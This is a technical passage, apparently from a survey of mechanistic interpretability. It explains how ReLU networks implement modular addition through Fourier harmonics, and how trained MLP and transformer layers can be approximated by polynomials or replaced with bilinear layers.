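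ReLU is the sum of a linear half and an absolute-value half, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \frac{x}{2} + \frac{\lvert x\rvert}{2}$. The linear half produces only the term $\frac12\cos t$, which drops out of the integral, so the $\cos 2t$ term that the layer needs comes entirely from the absolute-value half. A square would also work, since $\cos^2 t = \frac12 + \frac12\cos 2t$. An odd function, one with $\sigma(-x) = -\sigma(x)$, would fail because moving $t$ by half a turn reverses the sign of $\sigma(\cos t)$ but leaves $\cos 2t$ unchanged, so its series has no $\cos 2t$ term. Tanh is odd, so it would fail with these weights and no biases. These conclusions follow from arithmetic, and Yip and colleagues did not test them by changing the activation function.

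He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons without biases on addition modulo 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. The table shows their accuracies alongside the second harmonic, which is calculated from the formulas for a wave of height 1.

| Replacement | Second harmonic of $\sigma(\cos t)$ | Accuracy (%) |
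|---|---|---|
| ReLU (original) | 0.21 | 100 |
| $\lvert x\rvert$ | 0.42 | 100 |
| $x^2$ | 0.50 | 100 |
| $x^4$ | 0.50 | 100 |
| $e^x$ | 0.27 | 100 |
| $x$ | 0 | 4.1 |
| $x^3$ | 0 | 3.6 |

Random guessing would give 4.3 per cent. The activation function's exact shape therefore hardly matters for this trained network, as long as the function has a substantial even part. GELU and SiLU are also the sum of $x/2$ and an even function, so the same argument applies to them.

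*ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, an earlier workshop version of Yip and colleagues' work, presents the result as overturning the idea that neurons are merely on-off switches. The Fourier series supports this for this network. A neuron that output 1 when on and 0 when off would apply a step function, which is a constant plus an odd function, so its output would have no second harmonic. The layer relies on that harmonic, so its computation depends on how strongly each neuron is on.

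### Judging an explanation by what it can prove

Yip and colleagues test whether their explanation makes it possible to guarantee something about all the network's outputs with much less computation than running the network on every input. Running every input shows what the network does without requiring any understanding of it, but an explanation that passes this test must capture something about how the network works. This unusual test comes from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), who applied it to transformers that have no MLP layers and find the largest of several numbers.

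The guarantee for the integral relies on the curve's slope never exceeding 2, so at a distance $d$ from the point where a neuron samples the curve, the curve differs from the height of that neuron's rectangle by at most $2d$. Adding up these differences gives the largest possible error from the rectangles, and a second term accounts for outgoing phases that are not exactly twice the incoming ones. The result depends on the neurons' phases and weights but not on $a$, $b$ or $c$, so one calculation covers every input. The number of steps in this calculation grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

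| Frequency | Measured error | Proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

All values are relative to the average size of the integral, so always guessing zero would give an error of 1. The limits are below 1, so they prove that the approximation is better than guessing zero, but they are more than ten times the measured errors. When the rectangles are laid side by side, many don't cover the phase at which their neuron samples the curve. In practice the errors of neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues found no efficient way to account for this.

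The table covers only the absolute-value half of ReLU. The linear half integrates to zero, which makes a relative error meaningless, and it can be multiplied out into a matrix anyway. An appendix repeats the calculation for the whole function. Dividing the resulting error limits by the average size of the integral gives 1.31, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.81. The limit for frequency 12 is above 1, so it doesn't show that the layer approximates the integral at that frequency.

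The bounds are also too loose to prove that the correct answer always gets the highest score, and they leave out smaller contributions, such as the connection that bypasses the MLP layer. Yip and colleagues list a complete bound as future work. The measured errors of 3 to 5 per cent are stronger evidence that the explanation is accurate. The proof shows that the explanation is also shorter than a table of results.

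The researchers trained 150 more networks with different random seeds to check that the first was not a special case. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its incoming and outgoing weights, leaving aside neurons dominated by a constant. In another 27, fewer than ten neurons had different main frequencies in the two sets of weights. They examined the 100 more closely, and in 78 the relation between the phases had an $R^2$ above 0.9 for every main frequency. The measured errors were all below 0.1 for 82 per cent of the 358 main frequencies in these 100 networks. For this group, the median proven limit on the error was 47 per cent of the integral's average size. The account therefore seems to describe most networks trained this way, but about a third did not qualify for the closer examination.

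### A second frequency for the difficult pairs

The pizza algorithm has a weakness when $a$ and $b$ lie on opposite sides of a circle. Their midpoint is then close to the centre, so the factor $\lvert\cos(k(a-b)/2)\rvert$ is close to zero and that circle gives all answers nearly the same score. The trained network's scores didn't show this pattern clearly. The pizza formula fitted them with an $R^2$ of 0.86, while the clock formula, which lacks the factor, reached 0.98. When Yip and colleagues counted only what passes through the absolute-value half of ReLU, the pizza formula fitted better, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 against 0.85 for the clock formula.

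The difference comes from a weaker wave in each neuron's pre-activation, with twice the neuron's main frequency. Neurons with frequency 12, for instance, also respond to frequency 24. The phase of this second wave is about $2\phi_i + \pi$. Since it already has the frequency that the output needs, the linear half of ReLU can pass it on unchanged. It adds a term proportional to

$$-\cos\big(k(a-b)\big)\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

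When $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, $\cos(k(a-b))$ is −1, so the term favours the correct answer where the main wave contributes nothing. If this term were a quarter as large as the main one, the combined signal's strength would range from 0.25 to 0.75 instead of from 0 to 1.

The linear half of ReLU therefore contributes to the second frequency but not to the main one. (An appendix mistakenly swaps the integrals for the two halves, giving zero for the absolute value.) In the networks with other random seeds, the second-strongest frequency was twice the main one in about 84 per cent of neurons.

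### How training produces the waves

The integral explains how the finished network works, but not why training arrives at these weights. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) address this in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. They studied networks with one hidden layer and separate incoming weights for $a$ and $b$, and approximated how the weights change while they are still small. Near zero, a smooth activation function is roughly

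$$\sigma(h) \approx c_1h + \tfrac{c_2}{2}h^2,$$

where $c_1$ is its slope and $c_2$ its curvature.

The leading terms that contain only the slope depend on how well one of the two numbers predicts the answer. In modular addition it doesn't predict it at all: if $a$ is 5, every answer is equally likely until we know $b$. These terms therefore cancel, and the curvature drives learning. For each neuron, let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be complex numbers that give the strength and phase of one frequency in the weights for $a$, the weights for $b$ and the outgoing weights. Then

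$$\dot u \approx C\,w\bar v - \lambda u, \qquad \dot v \approx C\,w\bar u - \lambda v, \qquad \dot w \approx C\,uv - \lambda w.$$

The dot means rate of change, the bar means reversed phase, $C$ is proportional to $c_2$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, which continually pulls all weights towards zero. Each quantity grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. The frequency with the best starting values therefore grows increasingly fast and outpaces the others, while weight decay removes those that grow too slowly. Wang and colleagues derive the waves from statistics of the training data, whereas He and colleagues had earlier found the same competition by assuming waves from the start.

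The equations also explain why the outgoing phase moves towards the sum of the phases of $u$ and $v$, which is the phase of the product $uv$. A forum post, *Interpreting modular addition in MLPs*, had already proposed this relation for trained ReLU networks. In Yip and colleagues' transformer, both numbers reach a neuron through the same weights, so the two phases are equal and their sum is twice the incoming phase.

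In a small test with GELU and addition modulo 7, about half of the 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations predicted that frequency correctly for 93 per cent of them. The theory doesn't strictly apply to ReLU, whose curvature is undefined at zero because it has a corner there, but ReLU networks developed similar patterns. A linear network could hardly learn even its training examples, and a network with tanh, which has zero curvature at zero, did badly on new pairs.

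Results for tanh differ between studies. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained tanh networks on addition modulo 97 that answered 99.6 per cent of new pairs correctly. Their outgoing phase was either the sum of the incoming phases or half a turn away from it. Biases could explain both cases. A bias shifts the pre-activation away from zero to where tanh is curved, and the curvature has opposite signs for positive and negative biases, which would account for the half-turn difference. Swaroop left the question to future work, and the two studies differ in other ways, including the amount of training data.

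### The same task with a different role for ReLU

Swaroop's ReLU networks, which have separate weights for $a$ and $b$, use the same phase relation but a different shape of wave. The incoming weights are close to square waves. With ideal square waves that alternate between 1 and −1, a neuron's pre-activation can only be 2, 0 or −2, and ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0. The neuron is on only if $a$ and $b$ both fall where their waves are high, so ReLU works as a logical "and".

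Cosines are evidently common too. He et al. found almost perfect cosines in their ReLU network, and *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* reports sums of two cosines in the first layer across many architectures and training settings. Swaroop compared square and cosine incoming waves in networks built by hand with random phases. With 128 ReLU neurons, square waves gave 79.7 per cent accuracy and cosines 74.8 per cent. With the activation function $x^2$, square waves gave 98.6 per cent and cosines 99.97 per cent. The best weights therefore depend on the activation function.

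The frequencies and phases seem to matter more than the exact shape of the waves. Swaroop also trained ReLU networks with 30 per cent of the labels wrong, and they answered only 0.4 per cent of new pairs correctly. Replacing each neuron's weights with ideal waves of the same main frequency and phases raised accuracy to 95.8 per cent. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1 per cent, which is chance, so the information came from the trained network.

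ReLU networks can also add without waves. Let $s = a + b$ be an ordinary sum between 0 and 116. Then

$$s \bmod 59 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 59\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 58) + 59\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 59).$$

If $s$ is at most 58, the last two neurons output 0. From 59 on, their difference is 1, so the formula subtracts 59. Three neurons are therefore enough when the inputs are exact whole numbers. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) gives a construction for addition modulo $N$ that also tolerates small input errors and uses at most $4N + 2$ neurons, or 238 for $N = 59$. As with the two networks for $\lvert x\rvert$, quite different hidden neurons can compute the same result.

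### An activation function that suits the task

A sine can do in two neurons what the trained transformer does with hundreds of ReLUs. Huang and Li (2025) study this in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, where a network adds $m$ numbers modulo $p$. Let $S$ be their ordinary sum and let $k = 2\pi/p$. One neuron computes $\sin(kS)$ and the other, with a bias of $\pi/2$, computes $\cos(kS)$. With outgoing weights $\sin(kc)$ and $\cos(kc)$, the score for answer $c$ is

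$$\sin(kS)\sin(kc) + \cos(kS)\cos(kc) = \cos\big(k(S-c)\big),$$

which is largest for the correct answer, however many numbers there are. Sine is an odd function, but the argument against tanh doesn't apply, because these neurons receive the sum itself and not a wave of half the required frequency.

Huang and Li prove that a ReLU network without biases needs at least $(m-p)/(p+2)$ neurons to add $m$ numbers modulo $p$. For two numbers this bound is negative, so it doesn't constrain the transformer above. For 1,000 numbers modulo 59, it requires at least 16 neurons. They also prove that such a network can't be correct for two different values of $m$ unless these leave the same remainder modulo $p$. For example, the network receives a count of how often each number occurs, so five ones and seven ones are the same input apart from scale. Without biases, scaling the input scales all the network's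 scores equally. The network must therefore give the same answer to both, although the sums modulo 59 are 5 and 7.

In their experiments, sine networks generalised better than ReLU networks of the same design. They stayed almost perfect on sequences far longer than those in training, where ReLU networks fell to chance. The comparison favours sine because the task is periodic and the designers knew that. Still, it suggests that the ReLU layer in Yip and colleagues' network is partly compensating for ReLU's poor fit to the task.

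### How much depends on known mathematics

Yip and colleagues could solve their integral because every quantity in it is a wave on a circle, and researchers knew to look for waves because the theory of modular addition is well understood. The general method works only if the neurons can be ordered along one dimension, here the phase, so that their contributions change smoothly from one neuron to the next. The outgoing weights must also match the gaps between neighbours. Nobody knows whether the neurons in a language model's MLP layer can be ordered this way. Even if they can, the integral may have no simple formula.

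Yip and colleagues say their method is very labour-intensive and needs automated tools to be practical. They hope some steps will carry over to cases without a closed formula, such as separating the input directions that affect the answer from those that don't.

Wang and colleagues offer a way to predict the right kind of wave from the data. They tested it on exclusive or, which compares two numbers bit by bit, using numbers from 0 to 63. Their equations predicted weights built from Hadamard functions, which take only the values 1 and −1, and the trained networks developed such weights. The method still requires a task whose statistics have a shared set of basic patterns. Modular addition and exclusive or meet this requirement because both are group operations in the mathematical sense, but predicting the next word of a text is not one.

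## Rewriting a trained layer as a polynomial

The integral that explains Yip and colleagues' network is specific to modular addition. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) describes a procedure that needs no theory of the task. It replaces a trained layer with the closest linear or quadratic function. A linear function has one coefficient for each input, and a quadratic function also has one for each product of two inputs. The coefficients on these products show which inputs the layer combines.

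ReLU is not a polynomial, so the replacement must be wrong for some inputs, and one must decide which inputs matter most. Belrose and Rigg assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions, with a given mean and covariance. Among all distributions with that mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so it assumes the least additional structure. They want the coefficients to reflect the model rather than peculiarities of a dataset. The assumption also lets them calculate the best coefficients directly from the weights.

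### The closest linear function

Take a layer $f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1) + b_2$ whose inputs have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The linear function $Bx + a$ with the smallest average squared error is the one from ordinary regression:

$$B = \mathrm{Cov}[f(x), x]\,\Sigma^{-1}, \qquad a = \mathbb{E}[f(x)] - B\mu.$$

Normally one would estimate these averages by running the layer on data. With Gaussian inputs, however, each pre-activation $y_i$ is also Gaussian, and its mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $d_i$ follow from the weights. Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables, then gives

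$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\sigma(y_i), x_j\big) = \mathrm{Cov}(y_i, x_j)\;\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(y_i)].$$

In words, an activation varies with an input as strongly as its pre-activation does, multiplied by the average slope of the activation function. (The paper prints $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(y_i)x_j]$ on the left, which is correct only if $x_j$ has mean zero.)

ReLU has slope 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Its average slope is therefore the share of inputs for which the neuron is on, $p_i = \Phi(m_i/d_i)$. If $P$ is the diagonal matrix of these shares, the covariance of $f(x)$ and $x$ is $W_2PW_1\Sigma$. The two covariance matrices cancel, which leaves

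$$B = W_2PW_1.$$

Within a single linear region, the network's matrix is $W_2DW_1$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The closest linear function to the whole network has the same form, but the share of inputs that turn each neuron on replaces its 1 or 0. Its matrix is the average of the matrices of all the regions, weighted by how often an input falls into each.

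GELU's average slope also has an exact formula. For other activation functions, a computer can find it with a numerical integral over one variable.

### One ReLU neuron

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation $x$ follows a standard normal distribution. The neuron is on half the time and its average activation is $1/\sqrt{2\pi} = 0.399$, so the best line is

$$0.399 + 0.5x.$$

The variance of ReLU($x$) is $\frac12 - \frac1{2\pi} = 0.341$, and the variance of the line is 0.25. Dividing the second by the first gives the 73 per cent quoted at the start.

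For the quadratic, the coefficient of $x^2$ is half the average second derivative of ReLU. The slope changes only at zero, where it jumps by 1, so this average is the height of the bell curve at zero, 0.399. The best quadratic is

$$0.199 + 0.5x + 0.199x^2.$$

The new term adds $\frac1{4\pi} = 0.080$ to the variance explained, for a total of 97 per cent.

| $x$ | ReLU | Best line | Best quadratic |
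|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −2.10 | 2.69 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.90 | 7.69 |

The quadratic has no off state, because its output comes close to zero at an input of −2 but rises again as the input becomes more negative, reaching 2.69 at −5. The score of 97 per cent is still correct, because a standard normal variable falls outside −5 to 5 less than once in a million draws.

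ReLU is the sum of $x/2$ and $\lvert x\rvert/2$. The polynomial's linear term reproduces $x/2$ exactly, and its $x^2$ term covers about 88 per cent of the variance of $\lvert x\rvert/2$. Higher degrees add little. A cubic term adds nothing, and a quartic term raises the share of ReLU's total variance covered to 98.6 per cent. The error falls slowly as the degree rises because ReLU has a corner at zero. According to *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (2020), a typical error of $\delta$ requires a degree of about $\delta^{-4/3}$, so halving the error requires roughly two and a half times the degree.

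These percentages hold only for a neuron that is on half the time. For a neuron with a bias, the percentages follow from the variance formulas in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) and the coefficient formulas in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), with the standard deviation of the pre-activation held at 1.

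| Mean pre-activation | Neuron on (%) | Line explains (%) | Quadratic explains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 94 | 98 |
| 0 | 50 | 73 | 97 |
| −1 | 16 | 37 | 80 |
| −2 | 2.3 | 9 | 35 |
| −3 | 0.1 | 1 | 6 |

A quadratic is thus likely to describe a neuron that rarely turns on poorly. *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* (2024) proves more generally that, as the bias becomes more negative, the share of the neuron's output that polynomials of any fixed degree can capture shrinks to zero.

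### Why sums of neurons behave differently

A layer adds up many neurons, and the share of variance explained for each neuron does not determine the share for the sum. Take ReLU neurons without biases, with weight vectors $w_i$ of length 1, outgoing weights $a_i$ and standard normal inputs. The linear and quadratic parts of the sum are

$$\tfrac12\sum_i a_i\,(w_i\cdot x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.199\sum_i a_i\,(w_i\cdot x)^2,$$

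apart from a constant. (*Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (2021) gives the version with biases.) Either part can cancel while the other remains. The linear parts cancel in ReLU($x$) + ReLU($-x$), where a quadratic explains 88 per cent of the variance, and the quadratic parts cancel in ReLU($x$) − ReLU($-x$).

Neurons that respond to similar inputs tend to make the sum more linear. If the pre-activations of two such neurons have correlation $\rho$, the covariance of their activations is

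$$\frac{\rho}{4} + \frac{\rho^2}{4\pi} + \text{terms in } \rho^4, \rho^6, \dots$$

as follows from an expansion in *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024). The first term comes from the linear parts of the two neurons and the second from the quadratic parts. At $\rho = 0.3$ they are 0.075 and 0.007. A sum of very many neurons with equal outgoing weights and this correlation between every pair would therefore be about 91 per cent linear, although each neuron alone is 73 per cent linear.

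The opposite can happen too. Consider

$$\lvert x_1\rvert + \lvert x_2\rvert - \frac{\lvert x_1+x_2\rvert}{\sqrt2} - \frac{\lvert x_1-x_2\rvert}{\sqrt2},$$

which takes eight ReLU neurons, two for each absolute value. A quadratic explains 97 per cent of the variance of each neuron but none of the variance of the whole. The linear parts cancel within each pair, and the quadratic parts cancel because $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ equals $\frac12(x_1+x_2)^2 + \frac12(x_1-x_2)^2$. The function itself is not constant: it is −0.41 at (1, 0) and 0.59 at (1, 1). Whether a trained layer is close to a quadratic is therefore something one has to measure.

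### Calculating the quadratic

Finding the best quadratic is again a regression, with every product $x_kx_l$ as an extra input. It requires the average of $\sigma(y)\,x_kx_l$ for each neuron and each pair of inputs. Belrose and Rigg split each input into a part that the pre-activation predicts and a remainder, $x_k = \alpha_k + \beta_k y + \varepsilon_k$. For Gaussian variables the remainder is independent of $y$, so multiplying out gives

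$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(y)x_kx_l] = \beta_k\beta_l\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(y)y^2] + (\alpha_k\beta_l + \alpha_l\beta_k)\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(y)y] + \big(\alpha_k\alpha_l + \mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon_k,\varepsilon_l)\big)\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(y)].$$

Every average on the right involves only one variable. The paper prints the last bracket as a product, $\alpha_k\alpha_l\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon_k,\varepsilon_l)$. This must be a misprint, because if $x_k$ and $x_l$ are the same input, with mean 0 and variance 1 and unrelated to $y$, the left side is $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(y)]$ but the printed version gives zero.

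The method also covers gated layers, because both factors in such a layer are Gaussian before the activation function acts. It works for any degree in principle, but a degree-$n$ polynomial for a layer with $k$ inputs and $d$ neurons requires a table of $dk^n$ numbers, and Belrose and Rigg consider degree 2 the limit for large models.

### From linear to quadratic during training

Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which they trained on MNIST digits. They saved the network at intervals and calculated how well a linear and a quadratic function matched each saved version. For the inputs they used a mixture of ten Gaussians, one per digit, with the means and covariances of the real images. People have trouble distinguishing samples of this mixture from real MNIST digits.

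Both approximations improved in the first few hundred training steps. The linear fit began to worsen sharply between 500 and 1,000 steps and kept worsening until about 4,000. The quadratic fit stayed nearly constant over the same period, and at the end of training it still explained over 95 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs. Belrose and Rigg conclude that the network first learned to use individual pixels and then pairs of pixels.

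This order seems plausible given Wang and colleagues' equations for small weights. The terms for the activation function's slope cancel in modular addition, but they need not cancel for MNIST, because a single pixel carries some information about the digit. A linear stage can therefore come first. The early improvement of both fits is less certain. It disappeared when Belrose and Rigg compared predicted class probabilities instead of raw outputs, but the later worsening of the linear fit remained.

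Belrose and Rigg obtained the 95 per cent figure by calculating the coefficients with the exact formula for standard normal inputs, then adjusting them by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. With 784 pixels there are 307,720 products, and the regression needs a covariance table with about 95 billion entries, too large for their graphics card. For standard normal inputs the problem is easy because the table is zero off the diagonal. The error has no false minima, so the adjusted coefficients should be close to the best quadratic, but gradient descent left visible noise in the measurements. They also measured the fit on samples from the mixture rather than on real digits.

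The quadratic has more than 300,000 coefficients per digit, which makes it hard to read directly. Belrose and Rigg use eigenvectors to reduce them to a few pixel patterns, a technique taken from work on networks whose layers are quadratic by design. For the digit 3, these patterns and the linear coefficients looked most like a 3 between about 4,000 and 16,000 training steps, after which the network began to overfit.

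### Removing directions from the images

A close fit on Gaussian samples doesn't guarantee that the approximation has found what the network relies on, so Belrose and Rigg also intervened on the images. The linear coefficients form a matrix with 784 rows and 10 columns. Its singular value decomposition yields ten perpendicular directions $u_1, \dots, u_{10}$ in the space of images, ordered by how strongly each affects the ten class scores. The researchers removed the first $k$ of them from every test image:

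$$x \;\mapsto\; x - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(u_i\cdot x)\,u_i.$$

Removing four directions brought the ReLU network's accuracy below 50 per cent. Removing all ten left it little better than guessing, although people could still read the digits. The linear approximation must fail when all ten are removed, because it then gives every image the same scores. The calculation doesn't guarantee that the ReLU network will also fail, so the result is good evidence that the network depends on these directions.

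Belrose and Rigg report no comparison with removing ten other directions, such as those in which the images vary most, so it is unclear how specific the effect is. The test also provides more evidence about the linear part of the network than about its nonlinearity. Accuracy of the quadratic approximation fell along with the others, but the directions came only from the linear coefficients. Testing whether the network uses the quadratic terms as the approximation suggests would require removing directions that matter only to those terms.

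### Taylor expansions through several layers

Belrose and Rigg's formulas apply to one hidden layer, because the outputs of a ReLU layer are no longer Gaussian. Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021), in *NN2Poly*, had already converted deeper networks into polynomials by a different route. They replace each activation function with its Taylor expansion around zero, which for tanh begins

$$\tanh(u) \approx u - \frac{u^3}{3}.$$

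Each first-layer pre-activation is a linear function of the inputs, so each first-layer activation becomes a cubic polynomial. The next layer takes weighted sums of these polynomials, applies the expansion again, and so on to the output. The degree triples with each layer, so four layers of cubics give degree 81. Morala and colleagues therefore drop all terms above a chosen degree, usually 3.

A Taylor expansion matches a function at one point, whereas a least-squares fit spreads its error over a whole distribution of inputs. The cubic Taylor polynomial for tanh around zero gives 0.458 at $u = 0.5$, where tanh is 0.462, but it gives −0.667 at $u = 2$, where tanh is 0.964. ReLU has no Taylor expansion at zero because it has a corner there. Morala and colleagues scale the inputs to lie between −1 and 1 and, during training, constrain the absolute values of each hidden neuron's weights to add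 up to 1, which keeps every pre-activation in a tanh network between −1 and 1.

In one test, two networks with three hidden layers of 100 tanh neurons, one constrained and one unconstrained, were trained on data generated from $4x_1 - 3x_2x_3$ plus noise. The polynomial closely matched the constrained network but not the unconstrained one. Over ten constrained networks, the two largest average coefficients belonged to $x_2x_3$ and $x_1$, the two terms in the original formula. However, the constrained network learned more slowly, and constrained networks with sigmoid or softplus (a smooth curve similar to ReLU) had trouble learning their task.

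Morala and colleagues also converted a three-layer tanh network that predicts one of seven forest types from 54 measurements of a plot of land. It was right for about 72 per cent of the test plots.

| Highest degree | Terms per forest type | Same prediction as the network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 99.3 |
| 2 | 1,540 | 99.3 |
| 3 | 29,260 | 95.3 |

The polynomial got worse when its degree was raised to 3. With a least-squares fit, raising the degree cannot increase the squared error on the inputs used for fitting. Morala and colleagues explain that higher-order Taylor terms grow faster outside the range where the expansion is accurate.

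Agreement of 99.3 per cent at degree 1 means that this network was nearly a linear classifier. The paper doesn't say whether the weight constraint applied to it, but the constraint would encourage that outcome. It keeps pre-activations close to zero, more so in deeper layers, and tanh is almost linear near zero. The narrow networks from the approximation theorems used the same part of the curve to pass numbers along unchanged. In such a case the polynomial is accurate because, after training, the activation functions act almost linearly on their inputs. The polynomial can still be useful. Its linear coefficient for elevation had the wrong sign for aspen, the only forest type that the network never predicted.

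### Polynomial fits to transformer layers

Belrose and Rigg leave transformers to future work. Later studies have fitted polynomials to transformer layers, but they used activations recorded on real text rather than the Gaussian formulas. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) examined all 36 MLP layers of three small language models, GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m. Whipp found the best linear map for each layer, froze it, and trained a quadratic term to predict the remaining error. The quadratic term consisted of 16 products, each of two learned weighted sums of the inputs.

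Adding the quadratic term increased the explained variance by less than one percentage point in the median layer and by at most 13 points in any layer. The increase did not correlate with how much variance the linear map left unexplained. In GPT-2's most nonlinear layers, where the linear map left more than 70 per cent of the variance unexplained, the quadratic term added less than one point. By comparison, it adds 23 points for a single ReLU neuron with zero bias and Gaussian input.

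Whipp infers that the missing computation is of higher order or spread over many interactions, but acknowledges that a larger quadratic term might recover more. With 768 inputs and 768 outputs, a full quadratic has about 227 million product coefficients, 48 times the number of parameters in the GPT-2 layer, while Whipp's term has fewer than 40,000. Whipp's data could not have determined a full quadratic, because each output has 295,296 products and Whipp recorded at most about 30,000 text positions per layer. A formula that calculates the coefficients from the layer's weights would avoid this shortage of data, but it would have to assume a distribution for the inputs.

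A small GELU network with about twice as many parameters as the linear map did not recover much either. In the second layer of llama-160m, the linear map explained 40 per cent of the variance, adding the quadratic term raised this to 47.5 per cent, and the small network explained 48 per cent. The simple replacements may therefore have failed because they were too small rather than because they were polynomials.

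Small gains in explained variance can matter for the model's predictions. Replacing the first MLP layer of llama-160m with a linear map raised perplexity by 76. Including the quadratic term reduced that increase to 43, even though it raised the variance explained by only 0.2 percentage points.

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the error left by a linear approximation of layers in GPT-2 Small, using the 10 per cent of text positions where that error was largest. The polynomials explained at most 6 per cent of this error in the tenth layer and 26 per cent in the last. Dividing the positions in the tenth layer into clusters and fitting each separately did not help. These figures exclude everything the linear map already explains, so they are not comparable with the 95 per cent for MNIST. There was also too little data for the higher degrees.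 Even with the inputs compressed to 50 numbers, a complete cubic has 23,426 terms, more than twice the number of positions tested.

Balogh's explanation is that the layers work as switches, turning nonlinear processing on for the positions that need it, and that smooth polynomials cannot reproduce this switching. In the last layer, the on-off states of eight neurons predicted with 79.2 per cent accuracy whether a position was among the most nonlinear quarter. Their exact activations did no better, at 78.8 per cent. But always answering "no" would be right 75 per cent of the time, so neither is a strong predictor. One neuron in that layer was on at 94.7 per cent of the positions where seven others were all off, but at 0.5 per cent of those where all seven were on. An untrained copy of the model did not show this pattern. Switching that neuron off changed perplexity by less than 0.1 per cent,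 and Balogh did not find the same clean pattern in the two larger GPT-2 models.

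## Layers designed to be readable: bilinear layers and softmax linear units

The polynomials that Whipp and Balogh fitted to trained transformer layers left most of the nonlinear part unexplained. Researchers can avoid the fitting by training a network whose layers are quadratic from the start. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, suggested bilinear layers for this purpose. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear maps of the input entry by entry and applies no other nonlinearity:

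$$f(x) = P\big((Wx)\odot(Vx)\big)$$

A bilinear layer is a gated layer without its SiLU. It lets researchers analyse the weights without interpreting any hidden neuron. Softmax linear units, which a team at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, are instead meant to make the neurons themselves easier to interpret. They make the neurons in a layer compete, in the hope that more of them will each respond to one recognisable thing.

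### One output as a sum of squares

Hidden neuron $a$ of a bilinear layer has two weight vectors, $w_a$ and $v_a$, and outputs the product $(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)$. Each output of the layer adds up these products with outgoing weights $p_a$:

$$\sum_a p_a\,(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x) = x^\top M x, \qquad M = \sum_a p_a\,w_a v_a^\top.$$

The entry of $M$ in row $j$ and column $k$ is the coefficient of $x_jx_k$. Since $x_jx_k$ equals $x_kx_j$, only the sum of $M_{jk}$ and $M_{kj}$ affects the output, so we can replace both entries with their average. The result is the symmetric matrix $Q = \frac12(M + M^\top)$, which gives the same output as $M$ for every input.

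A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, directions $e_i$ that it only stretches, shrinks or flips, so that $Qe_i = \lambda_ie_i$. If each $e_i$ has length 1, the output becomes

$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2.$$

Each term measures how strongly the input matches a single pattern, squares that value and multiplies it by the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. Ranking the patterns by the absolute value of their eigenvalues and keeping the top few gives the closest approximation to $Q$ possible with that many patterns.

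The simplest case is a single neuron that computes $x_1x_2$. Its symmetric matrix is

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $Q$ by $(1, 1)$ gives $(\frac12, \frac12)$, so the eigenvalue is $\frac12$. Multiplying it by $(1, -1)$ gives $(-\frac12, \frac12)$, so the eigenvalue is $-\frac12$. Scaling both vectors to length 1 divides them by $\sqrt2$, and the output is

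$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14\big[(x_1+x_2)^2 - (x_1-x_2)^2\big].$$

For inputs of 3 and 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network can use the same difference of squares to multiply.

Two hidden neurons can compute the same function by squaring $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$. Their weights are very different from those of the single neuron, but they give the same $Q$. Two bilinear layers compute the same output exactly when their symmetric matrices agree, so $Q$ removes the ambiguity that makes hidden neurons in a ReLU network hard to interpret.

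The eigenvectors are a little less definite than the matrix. For any number $s$ except zero,

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14\big[(x_1/s + s\,x_2)^2 - (x_1/s - s\,x_2)^2\big],$$

and only the requirement that the two patterns be perpendicular selects $s = 1$. Measuring $x_2$ in different units would select another value. The function determines $Q$, but splitting $Q$ into patterns also depends on how we measure the inputs.

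### Pairs of inputs

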